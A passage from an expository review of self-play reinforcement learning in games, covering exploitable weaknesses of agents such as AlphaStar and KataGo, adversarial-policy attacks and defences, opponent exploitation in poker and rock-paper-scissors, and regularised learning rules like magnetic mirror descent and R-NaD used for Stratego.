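which means that q has to be above about 3.2%. If one training game in a hundred features an air attack, the agent does better on average without the guns, and training will teach it not to build them. Training has then maximised exactly the score it was meant to. But an opponent outside training can attack from the air in every game.

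Researchers can often tell these cases apart from the saved games and checkpoints, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Origin | Evidence from training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Never discovered** | No member of the population plays this way well | A new source of strategies, such as exploiters or human games |
| **Forgotten** | An earlier checkpoint beats the attack | More games against old opponents |
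| **Too rare** | The attack appears in a small share of games | More games against the opponents that use it |

### Cannon rushes against AlphaStar

From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net's European ladder, the ranking system for ordinary online games, against players who had agreed to face it. It reached Grandmaster, the top rank. Huang and colleagues noticed the losses to cannon rushes in recordings of these games that DeepMind later released. They don't report how many such losses there were, so their observation shows that the weakness existed but not how often AlphaStar lost because of it.

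Huang and colleagues blame AlphaStar's vulnerability to cannon rushes, when both sides played Protoss, on poor scouting. In the recordings, AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and didn't know what its opponent was doing. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Better information about opponents helped their copy of AlphaStar against four fixed strategies, but none of these was a cannon rush. Their video of ROA-Star scouting and stopping a professional player's cannon rush is a useful demonstration, but it shows a game they selected.

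AlphaStar's training probably did discover the cannon rush, since human players used it and agents in DeepMind's separate league of January 2019 favoured it early on. Forgetting and rarity are both more likely explanations than a failure to discover it. Scouting also involves the same trade-off as the anti-aircraft guns, because a worker sent to scout stops gathering minerals. If few opponents in the league hid anything dangerous, scouting would have lowered an agent's average result. Distinguishing forgetting from rarity would require the league's old checkpoints and a count of the cannon rushes in its training games.

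AlphaStar could stop some attacks of this type. Smithsonian Magazine printed a DeepMind picture of it playing Zerg and holding off an opponent who had built part of a base next to its own. This is consistent with the Protoss losses, since each race had its own main agent, and the Zerg agent may have learned a defence that the Protoss agent lacked.

Other weaknesses are less well documented. The professional player Raza Sekha described a game that AlphaStar lost to an unusual army made up only of air units. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined recordings from people who thought they had played AlphaStar. Their opponent sometimes trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept using a failing plan. Some of these players may have been mistaken, because they had identified AlphaStar by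 its habits, mainly that it never used the keyboard shortcuts that strong players use to select groups of units.

### How MaNa won in January 2019

MaNa lost all five of his test games against AlphaStar in December 2018 but won a live game on 24 January 2019. His opponent in the live game was a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do, while the December agents could see every visible part of the map at once. DeepMind had trained the prototype for only seven days. GamesBeat's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* puts its experience at about 20 years of play, compared with 200 for the earlier agents.

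Shamus Young's column in The Escapist, *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, gives the clearest account of the game. AlphaStar had built a much larger army, mostly of one unit type, and was marching it towards MaNa's base. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but not win the game. AlphaStar turned its whole army round to deal with them. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away, and when it set out again, he brought them back. AlphaStar turned back each time, until MaNa had an army large enough to beat it.

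Other reports agree on the main point but differ in the details. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news post on a StarCraft fan site, credits careful scouting and an army of Immortals, heavy walking machines that are strong against AlphaStar's Stalkers. One reader commented that AlphaStar had been well ahead until it got stuck dealing with a Warp Prism, a flying transport. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) also describes MaNa repeatedly luring AlphaStar's army back, but says he used Stalkers.

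Young points out that AlphaStar could have responded well by leaving a few units at home, building fixed defences or a couple of flyers, or simply ignoring the raid and attacking. AlphaStar's parameters didn't change during a match, but its network had a memory of the game so far. Training could therefore have taught it to leave a guard behind after the second raid, but only if it had faced training opponents that raided in the same way. So Young is only partly right to conclude that AlphaStar was helpless because it couldn't learn during the game.

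Korzekwa considers three causes of the loss: the camera, the short training, and a flaw that all the agents shared. He thinks the first two mattered most. The prototype seemed less able than the December agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO, the other professional. Those agents had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But he finds it hard to dismiss a shared flaw, because nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any agent in the league had ever used MaNa's kind of raid. If none had, the December agents might have been vulnerable to it too.

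DeepMind's ratings don't show how well the prototype handled raids. They placed it above 7,000 points, well above DeepMind's estimates for both professionals and almost level with a similar agent that saw the whole map. But the ratings came from games inside the league, and they would have been just as high if no league opponent ever raided. The single loss is also weak evidence about overall strength. It is more informative that AlphaStar responded badly to the same situation several times in one game. A good test would have been to let MaNa try the same raids against the December agents.

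### Missing opponents or poor generalisation

Losses like these have two main explanations. Training may have lacked opponents who play in a certain way, in which case adding such opponents should remove the weakness permanently. Alternatively, the network may generalise badly because what it learns is too closely tied to the games it has seen. It would then still lose to new versions of an attack after training against old ones.

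Researchers can tell them apart by training the losing agent against the attack, freezing it, and training a new attacker from scratch. A computer can repeat this many times, though human players rarely get the chance to do it.

### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated wrestlers and penalty takers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an attacker that controlled an ordinary opponent in the same game. The attacker could change what the victim saw only by moving its own body. It could play against the victim any number of times but could not inspect the victim's parameters. Researchers call an attacker trained this way an adversarial policy.

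The attackers needed only about 3% as many training steps as their victims. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker learned to fall down and curl up into a ball, which would be useless against most opponents, but the runner lost its balance and fell as well. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did much better against this attacker. The blocker therefore won largely because of what the runner saw, not by physically stopping it. This result supports poor generalisation as the explanation, because the runner would have won if it had simply kept running.

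The researchers then trained the victim further against its attacker. The victim learned to beat that attacker, as the missing-opponents explanation predicts. But it became worse against normal opponents, and a newly trained attacker still beat it. Training against one extra opponent was not enough, though this experiment can't show whether training against many would have been.

Guo, Wu and colleagues extended attacks of this kind to StarCraft II in 2021. They found that training against a strong attacker also protected a victim from weaker ones. However, they didn't train new attackers against the improved victims, so their result doesn't show whether the protection would have lasted.

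### Training against many opponents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the effect of training an agent against more opponents. The opponents had the same network design and task, and differed only in their random starting parameters. They trained against the frozen agent, then the agent trained against all the frozen opponents, and the two sides continued to alternate. Finally, the researchers froze the agent and trained new attackers against it. Agents trained for 25 million steps and attackers for up to 50 million. In most of the tests, the researchers trained five agents and then three attackers against each.

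One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Attackers began to outscore agents trained by ordinary self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some of these agents were much harder to beat than others. Against agents trained with 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps. The benefit grew with the number of opponents, but with diminishing returns.

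This supports the missing-opponents explanation, but each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent itself, so the total training was 81 times as long, while the attack took only about twice as long. The agents with 80 opponents also lost once attackers had trained for long enough. Attackers facing the self-play agents did worse on average after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the attackers' training had become unstable. If so, the late results understate the self-play agents' weaknesses.

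The other game, Simple Push, provides evidence on generalisation. An aggressor tries to keep a defender away from a target, but only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target. At first, no attack worked. The researchers then let each player send its opponent one of 50 meaningless signals at every step. The signals had no effect on the game or the score, so a perfect player would ignore them. With these signals, attackers in the defender's role scored almost twice as much as the defender from normal self-play. Attacks also worked with 100 signals but not with 10.

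Unfamiliar signals most likely confused the aggressor's network, as the curled-up blocker confused the runner. The signals can't move a player or block a path, so no strategy was missing from training in the usual sense. A larger channel also made training less stable, so some victims may have been worse at the game.

Training against more than one opponent still helped. An aggressor trained against two did about as well under a new attack as the self-play aggressor did against its normal partner, and training against four, eight or 16 made no clear further difference. The two explanations therefore overlap, because a network can learn what to ignore from a little variety in training. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends mainly on how many broad strategies a game has, and less on how many positions. Laser Tag allows more variation than Simple Push,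 which fits this suggestion, but two games are too few to establish the pattern.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by self-play. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

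Unlike a normal opponent, the attacker could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network while planning its moves to predict how KataGo would reply, though it couldn't see the network's parameters. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones with more search. This avoids the problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess, where the trained opponent never won at first.

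An early attacker won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass before its territory was secure under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a simple hand-written rule and trained another attacker. The new one let KataGo build a closed ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and losing so many stones at once decided the game.

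More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost 72% of games with ten million search steps per move, far more than anyone would normally use. Search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and here those evaluations were wrong.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack from the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, so the attack didn't depend on predicting KataGo's exact replies. The trained attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, though much less often. A flaw peculiar to one set of parameters would probably not carry over to other programs, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as self-play or the type of network.

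Poor scouting also can't explain the loss, because both players in Go see the whole board. KataGo had all the information it needed to save the ring but misjudged the position.

### Three defences in Go

The attack alone doesn't show whether KataGo loses because self-play lacked such opponents or because it generalises poorly, since it may hardly ever have seen such rings in training. Better evidence comes from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), in which Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

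| Defence | How it works | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructed positions** | KataGo also trains from hand-made positions with ring-shaped groups | 91% |
| **Repeated attack and defence** | KataGo and an attacker train against each other in turn, for nine rounds | 81% |
| **Different network** | A vision transformer replaces the usual convolutional network | 78% |

The win rates are not a reliable ranking of the three defences, because the researchers trained a separate attacker for each. Some of the defences protected against known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker.

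The first two help decide between the explanations. Even after KataGo had trained on rings, most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further versions of the ring attack. If the only problem had been opponents missing from training, a new attacker should have had to find a different weakness. The defended networks had evidently learned to recognise particular rings, but not a general rule for when a ring is in danger.

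The third defence tested whether convolution caused the vulnerability. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might have trouble following a group all the way round a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but one trained by self-play was vulnerable as well, so convolution can't be the only cause. Both networks learned from the same kind of games, so a lack of variety in training could still be a cause.

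These experiments do not rule out that enough training would work. Nine rounds may be too few, and KataGo trained against a limited range of attacks in each. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, citing the need for defences that generalise more efficiently and for more variety in training. Their results do count against the idea that the number of broad strategies determines how many opponents an agent needs to train against, because KataGo kept losing to new versions of a single broad strategy, the ring attack.

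Newer experiments have not settled the question. *VGC-Bench* (2025) can't identify the cause because its Pokémon agents were not retrained and attacked again after exploiters beat them. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), training against a growing pool of exploiters worked better than training against one fixed opponent, which supports missing opponents as the cause. But those agents only had to learn when to resist a free rider, a far smaller task than judging every possible ring on a Go board.

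## Predictability: what an opponent learns over repeated games

An agent is predictable if an opponent who knows how it plays can guess its next action. An agent can be predictable without being exploitable, and vice versa. For example, Kellin Pelrine could beat KataGo without predicting its exact replies.

### When a known strategy is safe

In a game of perfect information, an agent can be completely predictable and still unbeatable. A perfect tic-tac-toe player could publish its reply to every position, and an opponent who studied the list could still do no better than draw. Chess and Go have such lists in principle, though nobody can compute them. Working backwards from the end of the game gives a best move for every position, and that move stays best even when the opponent expects it. KataGo lost its rings of stones because it misjudged them, and varying its moves would not have fixed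 that misjudgment.

When players must commit to a plan before seeing what the other is doing, an opponent who knows the plan can usually counter it, so a fixed plan is safe only if nothing in the game beats it. In the invented StarCraft example, a player who always rushes loses 65% of games to an opponent who knows this and prepares an early defence. The other two plans also have counters, so a sound player has to choose among all three at random.

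A player who uses the right mixture of moves doesn't have to keep the mixture secret. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player announces that a die will decide every throw, with each move equally likely. The opponent can't exploit this, because every reply still breaks even on average. The player only has to hide the result of each roll.

A player who shows each move a third of the time can still be exploited if the order has a pattern. Someone who rotates through rock, paper and scissors loses every game to anyone who notices. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a program that looks for subtler habits. After each throw, a player can repeat the same move, switch to the move that beats it, or switch to the move it beats. The program counts how often the player has made each of these choices, predicts the most common one and plays the move that beats the predicted throw.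 Against someone who repeats half the time and makes each switch a quarter of the time, the program wins half the throws, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, even though the player shows all three moves equally often.

In most games the right mixture is uneven. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, give the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king. Suppose the first player has a queen and passes, and the second player bets one more chip. At equilibrium, the second player always bets here with a king and bluffs with a jack with probability b = 1/3. The first player loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so it is exactly as good as folding when

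(2b − 2) / (1 + b) = −1, which gives b = 1/3

The first player would fold every queen if the second never bluffed, and would call every time if the second always bluffed. When the second player's bluffing rate is one third, knowing that rate doesn't help the first.

Choosing among plans at random protects an agent only against counters to individual plans. The agent that chose evenly among three StarCraft plans was hard to predict, but it still lost 80% of its games against the air attack, which beat all three.

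### What one-off matches hide

Opponents who don't know that a player always rushes might choose evenly among the three plans, and the rush would then win 60% of games. An opponent who does know can hold it to 35%. If every opponent plays only once, the test measures the 60% win rate.

AlphaStar's games on Battle.net in 2019 were a test of this kind. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymously to see how it performed when people used their "usual mix of strategies". AlphaStar did not learn from these games and had no information about who its opponents were. Vinyals and colleagues stopped the test of a half-trained version, whose rating was still rising, because its anonymity was compromised after 50 games. The final version played 30 games with each race, using several accounts partly to avoid identification.

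These conditions suited the researchers' purpose of estimating AlphaStar's strength against opponents whose play stayed roughly the same. The final version was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but the researchers acknowledge that this rating does not directly measure how well opponents could exploit it over repeated games. The professional MaNa also had little chance to learn and exploit an agent's weaknesses in his five test games in December 2018, because he faced a different agent in each.

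### ROA-Star's 20-game series

Huang and colleagues tested ROA-Star, their StarCraft agent trained with targeted exploiters, under nearly opposite conditions. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss professionals, each played ten games against the same frozen agent, then ten more a week later. They knew they were playing the agent, and the researchers encouraged them to look for its weaknesses in different ways. They could watch recordings of their games during the breaks. All games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

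ROA-Star drew 10:10 with both Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12:8. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried more strategies. Huang and colleagues add that it won best-of-three and best-of-five matches against everyone, apparently counting the opening games of each series. If so, it won at least three of the first five games against each player, and therefore at most seven of the last 15 against Jieshi and MacSed each. A best-of-five match, a common test for StarCraft agents, would have ended before the professionals caught up.

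Since ROA-Star won at least half its games against each player, Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that consistently beat it. The final scores are weak evidence for this because they include the early wins. An agent that won its first ten games and lost the next ten would also finish at 10:10. The samples are also small, so a 10:10 result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

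The results show that three strong players, with time to prepare, did not quickly find a way to win nearly every game. But 20 games is a very short search compared with the training of an exploiter, so such a way may still exist. In *VGC-Bench*, the Pokémon agent chosen for tests against people won all five games against an intermediate player and some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row, while trained exploiters won practically every game against the study's strongest agents.

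The payment may also have affected how much the professionals experimented. Cyan took a flat fee of 100 yuan per game. Jieshi and MacSed chose 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, so they earned less if an experiment failed.

It is also unclear what the professionals learned. They may have learned which plan ROA-Star would choose, found a kind of play it handled badly, or got used to an unusual opponent. More varied play would help only in the first case. ROA-Star could follow any of 193 human strategies on request, but the researchers tested it without requesting one. Repeating the series with a strategy picked at random before each game would show whether predictability had caused part of the decline.

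### A thousand throws against 43 programs

A good player of repeated games has to exploit weak opponents without becoming exploitable. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both using 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s. Some always play rock or follow the digits of pi, while others build detailed models of their opponents. A match lasts 1,000 throws, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The programs see every earlier throw of the match but are not told who their opponent is.

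The benchmark reports an agent's average score against all 43 programs and its average loss to the program that does best against it.

| Agent | Average score per match | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (competition winner) | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder (competition winner) | 255 | 5 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Regret minimiser | 165 | 16 |
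| IMPALA, trained against another IMPALA agent | 16 | 9 |
| Q-learning with a memory of one throw | −531 | 995 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 9 |

The even mixture's true loss is zero. It appears as 9 because the researchers took the worst of many noisy averages, so differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning method, became hard to exploit when it trained against another IMPALA agent, but it won almost nothing from weak programs. When it trained against the 43 programs instead, it averaged about 220. When it trained without ten of those programs, it scored 120–130 against those ten, so the ways it had learned to exploit opponents partly carried over to new ones.

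PopRL combines the two kinds of training by playing some games against another PopRL agent and the rest against the 43 programs. It also learns to identify which opponent it is facing. It came close to Iocaine Powder, but it had practised against the test opponents. The regret minimiser favours simple rules that would have scored well so far, such as copying the opponent's last move. Chinchilla had no training for the game. The researchers gave it the record of the match, asked it to predict the opponent's next throw, and played the counter. None of the learned agents beat either Greenberg or Iocaine Powder.

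Iocaine Powder predicts the next throw in several ways and considers several levels of second-guessing for each prediction. It then plays whichever approach would have done best so far. One option is to guess at random, which limits its losses against an opponent who out-predicts it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which reuses these programs to test strategies written by language models, attributes both winners' success to their large sets of predictors and counter-strategies.

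Lanctot and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict each program's next throw from the previous 20. Its accuracy on the competition entries ranged from 48% to 94%, compared with 33% for guessing. Much of this predictability is probably harmless. A program that discovers its opponent always plays rock will keep playing paper, which is easy to predict, but the rock player never takes advantage of it.

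The benchmark can still miss weaknesses that none of the 43 programs exploits. When the researchers trained new opponents against each program, the best new opponent won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the most successful opponent in the original set.

### The price of exploiting a weak opponent

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent could play paper with probability λ and otherwise choose evenly among the three moves. It earns 0.25λ per throw on average, but an opponent who switches to scissors earns λ. At λ = 1, the agent earns the most from the weak player but could lose every throw to a better one. At λ = 0.1, it risks 0.1 per throw and earns 0.025.

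AlphaExploitem is designed to make such gains in poker. Before each decision, its network takes as input a record of the earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong past checkpoints, a wider selection of older ones, and hand-written weak players, such as a "maniac" who nearly always raises. Murgoci and colleagues tested it in Kuhn poker and in Leduc poker, where it faced eight weak players from training and 12 new ones. The table below shows the average winnings per hand in Leduc; the last row averages the limits they calculated for each opponent.

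| Policy | Weak players from training | New weak players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy. Its winnings fell by about half when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, so it adapts to its opponents, including weak players it never faced in training.

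Murgoci and colleagues also report that AlphaExploitem nearly breaks even against an equilibrium policy, and take this as evidence that exploiting weak players does not reduce its basic strength. But this test can't show how exploitable AlphaExploitem is, because an equilibrium policy doesn't adapt to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock also breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. They don't report AlphaExploitem's own exploitability, and none of the weak test players adapts to its play. An opponent might fold too often for 50 hands until AlphaExploitem bluffs more, and then start calling.

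*StratFormer* (2026) warns that a best response may be highly exploitable if the agent's model of its opponent is wrong. Other methods limit this risk. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) restricts how far the agent may depart from safe play, according to its confidence, while *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) sets a budget for adapting to an opponent who may change. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) looks for responses that provably stay above a minimum result. It also accounts for what the agent can't learn about its opponents because players who fold don't show their cards.

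Confidence alone protects an agent poorly against deception, because the longer an opponent plays badly on purpose, the more confident the agent becomes that the opponent is weak. A guaranteed minimum payoff protects the agent even then, but to secure it the agent has to give up some of what it could win from opponents who really are weak.

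## Learning an equilibrium with a single regularised policy

Leagues, exploiters and diversity bonuses mostly change which opponents an agent trains against, but some researchers change the learning rule instead. If ordinary self-play fails because the policy circles the equilibrium, a rule that makes the policy spiral inwards could reach the equilibrium without a population of agents. The agent would train only against its current self, and its final policy would be the one to use.

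Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference policy picks every action equally often, the penalty discourages the agent from concentrating too heavily on a few actions, much like an entropy bonus.

### How a penalty damps the rotation

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their version magnetic mirror descent and the reference policy its magnet. Each update chooses the policy π that maximises

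average of q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the average result of action a against the current opponent, πₜ is the current policy and ρ is the reference. KL(π, ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/ρ(a)) over the actions π takes. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and the step size η sets how far one update can go. For a single decision, the solution is

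πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against its own copy, rock earns 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. With η = 1 and no penalty, the rule multiplies each probability by e to the power of its earnings. This gives 0.5, 0.321 and 0.195, or 49%, 32% and 19% after scaling. With α = 1 and an even reference, the rule also takes the square root of each number, which brings them closer together, and the result is 41%, 33% and 26%. Further steps give:

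| Step | Rock / paper / scissors, no penalty | Exploitability | Rock / paper / scissors, with penalty | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 49 / 32 / 19 | 0.30 | 41 / 33 / 26 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 43 / 42 / 16 | 0.27 | 36 / 36 / 28 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 21 / 61 / 18 | 0.40 | 32 / 35 / 32 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 9 / 20 / 71 | 0.51 | 33 / 33 / 34 | 0.003 |

Without the penalty, the policy's most likely move changes from rock to paper to scissors. By step 12 it is rock again, with a probability of 66%, higher than at the start. With the penalty, the most likely move still changes, but its margin over the others shrinks. The earnings push the policy around the equilibrium, as in the disc game, while the penalty pulls it inwards.

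Sokota and colleagues prove that the policy approaches its resting point exponentially fast in two-player zero-sum games if the step size is small enough relative to the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, η must be no larger than α. For games with several moves, their proof requires writing policies in a form that covers whole sequences of actions. Neural networks instead apply the rule separately at each decision. Sokota and colleagues have no proof for that version, but it also converged in their tests on small games.

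### Removing the bias

In rock-paper-scissors, the even reference is the equilibrium, but in most games it isn't, and the penalty then keeps the policy away from the equilibrium. In the invented StarCraft example, equilibrium play is 33% rush, 17% economic opening and 50% early defence. With an even reference and α = 0.2, the policy settles at 43%, 17% and 40%, and an opponent who always rushes earns 0.036 per game against it.

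This resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. *NashDreamer* notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference and a constant penalty therefore never reduces exploitability to zero.

One remedy is to weaken the penalty gradually. At α = 0.05, the same policy settles at 36%, 16% and 48%, with an exploitability of 0.014. But a weaker penalty damps the rotation less, so the step size has to shrink too.

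The other remedy is to move the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method of this kind called Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. It puts the penalty into the game's rewards. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player receives

r − α · log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + α · log(π′(b)/ρ′(b))

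where r is the ordinary reward, and π′ and ρ′ are the opponent's policy and reference. Each player's penalty goes to the other, so the game remains zero-sum. Once the policies settle, they become the new references, and the process starts again.

At a resting point, the gain from changing the policy balances the penalty for doing so. When that point becomes the reference, the penalty there drops to zero but the gain remains, so the policy moves again. It stops moving only when no change would bring a gain, and it is then at an equilibrium of the original game.

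Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. The researchers set both players' starting references to 99.9% heads, with α = 0.2. The first round below matches their result, and the later rounds follow from the same rule.

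| | Matching player shows heads | Other player shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |
| After round 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.005 |

They cite a proof that these resting points converge to the equilibrium. According to *NashDreamer*, no such proof is known for magnetic mirror descent with a moving reference or a weakening penalty. However, Sokota and colleagues found that both versions performed at least as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving small poker games. CFR+, an improved form of that method, outperformed both versions.

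### DeepNash in Stratego

DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights, so players have to bluff and guess. Each player can choose from more than 10^33 starting arrangements, far too many for the search methods that work in poker.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Perolat and colleagues interpret its training as convergence to an approximate equilibrium, but these results measure average strength rather than exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly in Stratego. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, also looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the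 team used what he found to improve the agent.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) questions the Gravon test. Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to try to exploit the same weakness twice. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it.

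### Seven algorithms in five games

In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the exact exploitability of agents from seven training algorithms. They used Liar's Dice and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3x3 Dark Hex. For every game and algorithm, they tried 50 combinations of settings, each with three random starting points. They then repeated the best five combinations with ten new starting points each, so that a lucky run could not decide the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

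| Algorithm | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Self-play with a regularised policy | Best overall and about equal |
| R-NaD | Self-play with a moving reference | Matched the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Neural version of fictitious self-play | Matched the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Growing population of best responses | Mostly poor, with occasional success in Dark Hex |
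| ESCHER | Neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation | Poor throughout |

PPO is a general-purpose method that limits the size of each update and can include an entropy bonus. It did not reliably reduce exploitability in the 2022 experiments with magnetic mirror descent, but those experiments used its default settings. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had been giving such methods too small an entropy bonus, because the usual settings come from single-agent problems. Their result supports this, so many earlier comparisons may have made population methods look better than they were.

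The comparison does not show that populations are useless. PSRO trains a new best response for each addition, so it divided its 10 million steps among many training runs. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and none of the seven algorithms was a league with exploiters. They also warn that four of their five games are similar and that all the algorithms seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The step limit may partly explain R-NaD's weaker results, since removing the bias matters most when a policy is already close to equilibrium.

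### Ataraxos and Generals.io

The 2025 study of Stratego, a larger game, introduced Ataraxos, an agent that learned from self-play alone for less than $8,000. Its training began with a strong penalty and large updates, then shifted to a weaker penalty and smaller updates. During play, it also estimates the opponent's hidden pieces and looks ahead before each move.

Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. This was a harder test than the one on Gravon because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for every win or draw. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces per player, Ataraxos without its look-ahead search beat him by 26 wins to 21 over 50 games. With search, it then won a second series 31 to 14, although he had already learned a good deal about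 its play.

Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too quickly during training brought rapid early gains but left the policy with too little randomness to keep learning, and often made it easy to exploit. This form of collapse can happen without a population. In search, a similar penalty keeps Ataraxos close to its trained policy. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 with this penalty but lowered it to 1,733 without it, because the unpenalised search relied on peculiarities of its own network that other opponents did not share.

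Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested the approach in a real-time strategy game. Players expand across a grid under fog of war, build up an army and try to capture the enemy's base. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, playing only against its current self, with an entropy bonus and a reward for the final result. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and beat the two highest-rated players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

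An earlier agent for the same game needed additional rewards during play. Its developers reported that without them, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The 2026 agent used no such rewards but trained for much longer, so more computation may be enough to escape a narrow strategy in this game.

For matches, however, it used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates, rather than the latest policy alone. The researchers suggest that the average preserves responses to opponents that the newest policy no longer meets. Late in training, the average was still 32 Elo points stronger than the newest policy. Averaging could provide some of the memory that old checkpoints provide, with little extra computation, although it may also help simply by smoothing out abrupt changes.

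Both agents faced people who could repeat a successful attack, so the agents are less likely to have an obvious weakness. But nobody has reported training an attacker against either of them, as researchers did against KataGo.

### What the argument assumes

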